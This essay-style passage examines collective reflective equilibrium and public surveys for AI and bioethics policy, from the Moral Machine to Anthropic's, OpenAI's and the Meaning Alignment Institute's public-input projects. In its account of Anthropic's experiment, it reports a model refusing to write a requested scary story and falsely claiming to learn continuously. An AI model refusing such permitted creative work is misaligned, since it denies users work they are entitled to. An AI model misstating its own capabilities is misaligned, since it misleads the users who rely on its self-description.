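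The count of two theories against one is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on who chooses the theories and how much they differ. The contractualist in this calculation assumes equal odds, an assumption Harsanyi made and Rawls rejected, so her calculation is almost the same as the utilitarian's. Adding strict egalitarianism as a separate theory would also change the count.

If a legislature decided to count age, a threshold would probably be easier to defend than a sliding scale, though it would still breach the German law. A rule that applied only to choices between children and the very old would use the age difference on which the two theories agree most clearly, and a camera would not have to estimate age as precisely.

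Players of the Moral Machine also favoured executives over homeless people, but this preference fails the screen much sooner. Most players set the slider for social status at equality, so the screen can discard the verdict because players rejected the corresponding rule, without appealing to Kant.

Even if the preference for sparing executives over homeless people passed the screen, a Kantian would reject it at once. A utilitarian might see some reason to support it if executives live longer and more comfortable lives, but would also have to count the fear and resentment it would cause and the harm to people who are already disadvantaged. A contractualist choosing a rule for a whole society would have to consider that she might be homeless. The rule also lacks the balance of an age rule, under which someone who lives a full life gains as a child what she loses as a pensioner, because a homeless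 man who never becomes an executive gets nothing back.

### Who decides what counts as prejudice

The result of the screen can depend on which experts run it, as Savulescu and colleagues' discussion of disability shows. In the newborn survey, respondents always gave priority to an infant without a disability, even when the other infant's disability was mild. People who regard disability as a mere difference would call this preference a prejudice and remove it at the screening stage, while people who think that some disabilities make life worse would keep it and compare it with the theories.

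There is evidence on both sides of that dispute. Many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. But Savulescu and colleagues think a condition such as permanent unconsciousness is arguably relevant to who should be saved. They conclude that the apparent match between public opinion and theory is inconclusive until researchers know more about how particular disabilities affect well-being. That conclusion is sensible, but it means the screen cannot always come first, because anyone who applies it to disability has to settle part of the moral question beforehand.

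Baderin compares several answers to the question of who should contribute what to a reflective equilibrium. The last row adds CREP:

| Version | Source of principles | Source of verdicts | Who reconciles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman Daniels | The philosopher | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | The philosopher, perhaps with the public |
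| David Miller | The public | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Baderin, following the early Rawls | The philosopher | The public | The philosopher |
| CREP | Mainly established ethical theories | The public, with some weight for experts | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and citizens |

Baderin opposes asking the public for principles because most people haven't worked any out. People also answer general questions differently from questions about particular cases. In an experiment by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, people asked in general terms denied that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but they tended to say that a particular talented person did deserve them. Baderin thinks philosophers are better at seeing how a principle applies to a case, but that years spent defending a theory can influence their verdicts on new cases.

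This is a problem for CREP's second step, which gives extra weight to intuitions that experts and the public share. If the experts' verdicts already reflect their theories, their agreement with the public is not an independent check, and the comparison in the third step will count those theories a second time.

Experts who consult the public may read their own views into the answers, as Wolff and de-Shalit's research shows. To revise a theory of disadvantage, they interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who worked with them. They were sympathetic to their participants and described themselves as open to influence. Baderin found that they added one item to their list of important human capabilities, being able to communicate in the local language, but more often reinterpreted what people told them to fit categories they already had. A committee that receives only a spreadsheet of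 clicks would find this even easier to do.

A committee could guard against this by publishing its screening rules before it sees the results, and by recording every preference it discards and why. Savulescu and colleagues recommend a similar check later in the process. They want people to audit the decisions that cars actually make, since it may be impossible to tell from the software alone whether it follows the policy.

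### Whether the survey makes a difference

If ethical theories can overrule the public, the survey may have no effect on policy. One way to check is to imagine the opposite result and see whether the policy would change. All three theories reject distinctions based on gender, so cars would ignore it whether players had preferred women, preferred men or never been asked. The policy on whether to save the larger group might change, because a public that strongly favoured tossing a coin would have strengthened the egalitarian side of a real dispute. The policy on age would probably change.

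The survey therefore has the most influence where the theories disagree, but the procedure has no definite rule for using it there. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that deliberators could weight conflicting theories by how well they capture the public's views, but this risks counting the survey twice. If two theories disagree about age and 70 per cent of the public favour sparing the young, deliberators might give 70 per cent of the weight to the theory that agrees with the majority. They might then report that both the public and the weightier theory support sparing the young, even though the theory's extra weight came from the same survey and adds no further evidence.

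Under Baderin's stricter test, a philosopher who never revises a principle because of the public's verdicts isn't really using reflective equilibrium. CREP, as its designers described it in 2021, fails this test by design. It revises only the policy at hand and doesn't try to improve ethical theories, because a government can't wait for that. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu later describes a version in which deliberators sometimes modify the theories and sometimes the intuitions, though he concedes that "it is not exactly clear" how they should choose between them. This version gives the public's verdicts more power in principle, but it also gives the deliberators more discretion.

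The difficulty arises partly because the survey is used for two purposes. *'Why Do You Ask?'* observes that bioethicists often leave unclear why they consult the public, for example whether they want help finding the right policy or presenting a position they already hold. Savulescu and colleagues want a policy that is both morally justified and politically legitimate, and admit that these aims can conflict. Deliberators should use principles common among the population for legitimacy, but the theories philosophers take most seriously for moral justification. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the philosophers' theories, with some allowance for public acceptance, but another committee could weigh the two differently and reach a different policy from the same survey.

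A survey could also contribute by raising a view that the deliberators had not considered. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* argues that questionnaires with predefined views cannot do this. The Moral Machine tested only the nine factors its designers had chosen. The kidney researchers began by asking which features ought to count, which left more room for unexpected answers.

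### Agreement across cultures

Savulescu and colleagues give extra weight to intuitions shared across cultures, much as a court might give extra weight to testimony on which several witnesses agree. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each of three countries has a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly. If they judge independently, all three will be right 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of the time and all three wrong 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or about 93 per cent.

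If all three countries inherited the answer from the same source, the second and third add no evidence, and the chance stays at 70 per cent. If that source is a prejudice, their agreement shows only that the prejudice is widespread.

Savulescu and colleagues quote a partial safeguard from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who recommends avoiding intuitions that are specific to one's own culture or that flatter one's own society at the expense of others. This rule would screen out a preference for compatriots, even if people in every country had one. If extended from societies to species, the rule also casts some doubt on the preference for humans over pets, since every player was human. It would not screen out the preference for executives, which also appeared throughout the world, because that preference does not flatter the players' society or most of the players.

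Agreement in the Moral Machine may also result from the game's design. Players everywhere saw the same pictures and had the same two options, so if the forced choice exaggerated a preference for women in Brazil, it probably did so in Japan too. Repeating the survey with a different question in a few countries would reveal such an exaggeration, but repeating the same survey in another hundred would not.

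The strength of some preferences also varies by country. Savulescu and colleagues point out that Eastern players cared more about sparing people who obey the law than about sparing the young, and that Southern players cared nearly as much about sparing high-status people as about sparing the young. A government that simply programmed the three strongest preferences would have to decide whether to use the worldwide ranking or its own country's.

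CREP leaves less room for rules to vary between countries. If a distinction by gender is unacceptable under all the theories, strong public feeling about it doesn't give a country a better claim to program it. Where the theories conflict, as on age, different countries could reasonably adopt different rules. A car might then have to change how it treats a child and a pensioner when it crosses from France into Germany. This is odd but not absurd, since drivers already have to follow different laws in different countries.

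A government would still have to choose whose answers to use. If it wants evidence of what is right, it should look at answers from everywhere, and disagreement abroad should make it less confident in its own public's view. If it wants legitimacy, it should look mainly at the people its law will bind. On age the choice may hardly matter, because the three groups of countries had the same preference and differed only in how strongly they held it.

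### A referendum instead

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare CREP with referendums, which someone who values legitimacy above all might prefer to a process involving experts. The question they consider is whether patients' responsibility for their own ill health should affect their access to care. They argue that a referendum's answer is too coarse, because it doesn't record voters' reasons or the conditions on their support, and that a referendum may let a majority oppress a minority.

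For example, a referendum might ask whether heavy drinkers should have lower priority for a liver. Like the kidney interviewees, some voters would count drinking against a patient because they blame drinkers, and others because it might damage the new organ. Others would want lower priority for drinkers who ignored treatment but not for those who never had access to it, and would have to give one answer for both. If 55 per cent voted yes, the government would know that it may change the rule but not which rule the majority wanted. Surveys with varied cases, followed by interviews or a citizens' jury, could separate these groups of voters.

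Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that CREP can provide stronger substantive legitimacy than a referendum. By substantive legitimacy they mean that the public takes part and that the policy reflects public views that are nuanced, responsive to reasons and filtered for bias. This definition strongly favors CREP, which was designed to produce such views. A defender of referendums would probably say instead that a decision is legitimate because each citizen had an equal vote and could see that it counted. By that standard, a citizen whose answer a committee discarded as biased did not have an equal say, even if her answer was biased.

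CREP can also be combined with democratic approval. Its output is a proposal, and its designers accept that in a democracy the people have the final say. A committee could use CREP to draft a detailed rule, and parliament or the voters could then decide whether to accept it. Voters would have a better question to answer, and a biased committee would face a check it doesn't control.

### Later uses and a deeper objection

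Researchers have since tried the procedure in medicine. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes a project by Grimwade and colleagues on studies in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. They ran one online survey for experts in these studies and another for British citizens. Researchers can compare the results of paired surveys like these to see where experts and the public agree, which they can't do with the Moral Machine's data.

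The National University of Singapore (NUS) funded a larger programme, led by Savulescu, with two million Singapore dollars from November 2022 to October 2026. The programme's applications include ventilator allocation in the pandemic and mandatory vaccination, according to NUS's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics*. The programme turns policies into ordered sets of steps so that people can see and dispute the values in each one. In its summary, deliberators also screen public values for "alignment with fundamental theories", whereas the 2021 article mostly kept screening separate from comparison with theory. If a value must agree with theory before it enters the deliberation, finding later that it agrees with theory shows nothing new.

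The approach is still expanding. On the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Bauer (2026, *Job*) advertised a research post in a national Singaporean programme named after collective reflective equilibrium.

A better screen would not satisfy some critics of the Moral Machine. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (Dumouchel, 2019) describes the experiment as essentially a market survey about whether people will accept a dangerous technology, with little to do with ethics. Savulescu and colleagues can partly agree, since they also deny that the raw answers settle anything. But if players answered as prospective customers, screening out prejudice would not turn their answers into moral judgements.

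*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that trolley surveys ask the wrong question, because they ask what an individual driver should do when the answer is to be used as a rule for every car. Such a rule is a social policy, and drivers are not the only people who can affect the outcome. A city might prevent more deaths with a lower speed limit or a safer crossing, but Moral Machine players cannot choose either. Screening their forty million answers would not reveal these measures, since the answers are only about whom to hit. Deliberators using CREP could still propose them because they also consult experts and citizens' juries.

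## Public surveys behind chatbot rules

The Moral Machine asked people to choose between two victims, so they had no way to propose a better rule. Three projects gave the public more say over how chatbots should behave. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write principles and vote on them. The Meaning Alignment Institute asked people to describe the values behind their choices and judge whether other values were wiser. OpenAI asked people around the world to rank a chatbot's answers and explain their rankings.

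### Principles written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Anthropic had compiled its own constitution, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,002 American adults supplied the principles.

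The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted junk submissions. The filter excluded people who had never heard of chatbots, although chatbots may affect them too.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The instructions explained that their votes would help set a chatbot's rules. Moral Machine players lacked both this explanation and the option to pass. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

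To choose among the 275, the researchers used group-aware consensus, a score intended to stop a majority from overriding a smaller group. Software first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. In this case it found two, so the score for a statement *s* was:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the proportion of a group that agrees with the statement. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300:

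| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 89.6% | 0.686 |
| Second | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.765 |
| Third | 98% | 40% | 80.6% | 0.392 |

An ordinary vote would put the first statement ahead of the second, but group-aware consensus reverses them. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The size of the groups does not appear in the formula, which means that group B can block a statement as easily as group A can. Even if everyone in A agrees, the statement fails unless 72.3 per cent of B agree too. (The real groups had 708 and 386 members in the raw data, which Anthropic published before removing invalid participants.)

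*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula answers this objection only for minorities that the software detects. The second statement would be accepted even if the 70 members of group A who did not support it were all disabled people with the same complaint. The score also protects minorities only against rules they dislike. A rule that matters greatly to group B fails if most of group A passes on it.

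### From votes to a constitution

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would go wrong. The cut-off therefore did not reflect a view about how much agreement is enough. Since the median statement scored 0.70, a slightly lower cut-off would have included many more statements.

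The researchers then merged similar statements, because an idea that appears several times has more influence on training. They reworded the results as instructions and ended up with 75 principles. All 75 counted equally, whether they had barely passed or had nearly everyone's support, and whether participants thought them vital or trivial.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. It left out statements that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither had the support of both groups. Selecting by consensus therefore removed a question on which a rule-maker might most want guidance. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when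 principles conflict.

### What the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of language understanding (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and arithmetic (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including disability.

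Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, a barely significant lead equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper's table labels the score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the score is described in the text as harmlessness.

The public's model matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so this may not be a failure. People may want a chatbot to keep quiet about politics even if it would have agreed with them, so a chatbot that follows the public's rules won't necessarily express the public's opinions.

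Some of the principles had effects their supporters probably did not intend. One was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one. The principle's supporters may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten anyone, without thinking of horror stories. Another principle favoured answers that indicate learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously, which is misleading and fits badly with the principles about honesty.

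The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the prompts don't show how often such answers occur. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles, a gap Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the public's constitution probably explains the lower bias, but we can't tell which of its principles mattered.

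Participants voted on other people's statements without discussing them or seeing how a principle would change a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest adding both steps. The public supplied and ranked the ideas, but the researchers chose which to use and how to word them.

### Rankings compared with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of principles. It already had rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people reviewed answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. One prompt was a request for a sexually explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*). The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language.

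Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own criteria. They were still judging individual cases, but they gave reasons for their judgments, unlike people clicking on an outcome in the Moral Machine.

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants did not review. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Four answers make six pairs. If agreement means putting the same answer in a pair first, 80 per cent is nearly five pairs out of six, compared with an average of three for a random ranking.

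This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The model's rankings could therefore match people's because of that training, even where the Spec is vague. Having the model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec itself.

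Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. It used a model to search for changes that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' rankings, and a researcher also read the responses and drafted changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method did not identify this preference.

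### What OpenAI accepted and what it didn't

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the company changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences. It rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and deferred one on erotica.

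OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. One persuasive political message may seem harmless to its reader, but a rule that allows such messages could let a campaign send a million of them, each aimed at one voter's fears. Participants also judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Trolley surveys have the same weakness when researchers treat judgments about one driver as a rule for every car.

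Even so, the company that sells the chatbot decided which public preferences were too risky, and participants could not overrule it. OpenAI also did not ask them whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant. It could have, since in February 2025 it had described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and model behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but in the 2025 study the public could only influence the rules.

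OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It suggested it might eventually offer several sets of defaults for people with different values. This could satisfy people with minority views on matters such as tone or explicit fiction, which mainly affect the user. It would work less well for political persuasion, because one user's setting would affect the people who receive messages written with the chatbot.

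In January 2026, OpenAI followed the study with CoVal, which starts from the same prompts but focuses on people's criteria and ratings instead of their rankings. Suppose two people prefer the same answer about vaccines, one because it is polite and the other because it cites evidence. Their criteria would show that they disagree about a rude answer with good evidence, even if nobody had written one yet.

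### A graph of wiser values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that many of the public constitution's principles are too vague to guide a chatbot. One of their examples is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Another example, "The AI should not give advice", is unfair because they list it as a shared value, but it had too little support to enter the constitution.

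"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" proposes a moral graph, in which arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in a particular context. A value here is a criterion that someone uses in making choices and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

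They tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 asks a participant what the chatbot should consider, and about choices the participant has made or people she admires.
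2. GPT-4 summarises her value on a card that lists what someone with this value pays attention to. She can ask for changes.
3. GPT-4 merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person has become wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the researchers add an arrow between the two values.

For example, a parent might move from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. She realises that she wanted discipline to help her son achieve something, and that curiosity does this better. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom when the question was how to motivate someone. They did not consider either igniting curiosity or fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, and both are important in their own way.

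The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value gains from each arrow that points to it, and gains more if the arrow comes from a value that itself ranks highly. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value, self-knowledge, wiser than curiosity. With PageRank's usual setting of 0.85, and a score of 1 for a value with no arrows pointing to it, the scores are:

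- Discipline: 1
- Curiosity: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- Self-knowledge: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

Curiosity and self-knowledge each have one arrow pointing to them, so a simple count would leave them tied. PageRank ranks self-knowledge first on the assumption that it is also wiser than discipline, although nobody has compared those two. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

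### Did participants accept the result?

About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers describe this second result as people endorsing the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think the position is fair and still prefer her own value.

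The moral graph also scored better than two 300-person Polis exercises on questions such as whether participants trusted the process. However, the moral graph's inventors ran all three, and people may like a personal interview more than a list of statements, regardless of what it produces.

The best evidence that the graph can help a minority comes from the abortion question. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. They expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often, in 22 per cent of these conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. Even a few people with relevant experience may therefore be able to persuade others, without anyone choosing them as experts. But this evidence concerns one value on one question, from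 about 13 conversations.

Participants were as likely to approve of a value from one of the other questions (38.3 per cent) as one from their own question (38.2). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are fairly vague, since a value that fits questions about both abortion and rioters' weapons may give little specific guidance on either.

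### What an interview can leave out

A published transcript shows how the interview can change a participant's view. One woman began by saying that abortion is murder. GPT-4 asked about her life, and she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. It then gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the project aimed to find values for a model that serves everyone. She accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians.

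The card in the transcript contains neither this restriction nor her claim that abortion kills someone. Klingefjord and colleagues see the move from slogans to personal values as a strength, because it makes the results harder for political campaigns to manipulate. But some slogans express a moral claim about how people must treat others. If an opponent of slavery had gone through this interview, a card about her own compassion would have left out her claim that people must not enslave others.

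GPT-4 also writes the stories that people judge, and a persuasive story could make almost any change look like progress. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they could test for it by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If a majority also called that change a gain in wisdom, the arrow would depend more on the writing than on the values.

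Where people's values conflict and no third value reconciles them, the graph provides no recommendation. Klingefjord and colleagues report that this happened only about 4 per cent of the time. For such cases, they suggest separate models for different groups or a vote. They had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published the paper, and a developer would still have to decide whether to use it.

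### Rules and cases together

Participants in the moral graph reflected more than those in the other two projects, because they explained their values and then considered alternatives. But reflective equilibrium also requires people to compare a rule with its results and revise one or the other. Anthropic's participants approved rules without seeing the answers those rules would produce, and OpenAI's judged answers without reviewing the rules. Participants in the moral graph started with a case but did not see how a chatbot guided by their values would answer it.

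Anthropic could have added this step by showing participants the refusal to write a scary story. Some might have kept the principle, while others might have changed it to say that a chatbot should not frighten people who haven't asked to be frightened. OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass manipulation to participants who wanted to allow tailored political messages, then asked them to decide again. If most had changed their minds, the company would have had public support for its refusal. Otherwise, it would have known that it was overruling a preference people held even after hearing its best argument.
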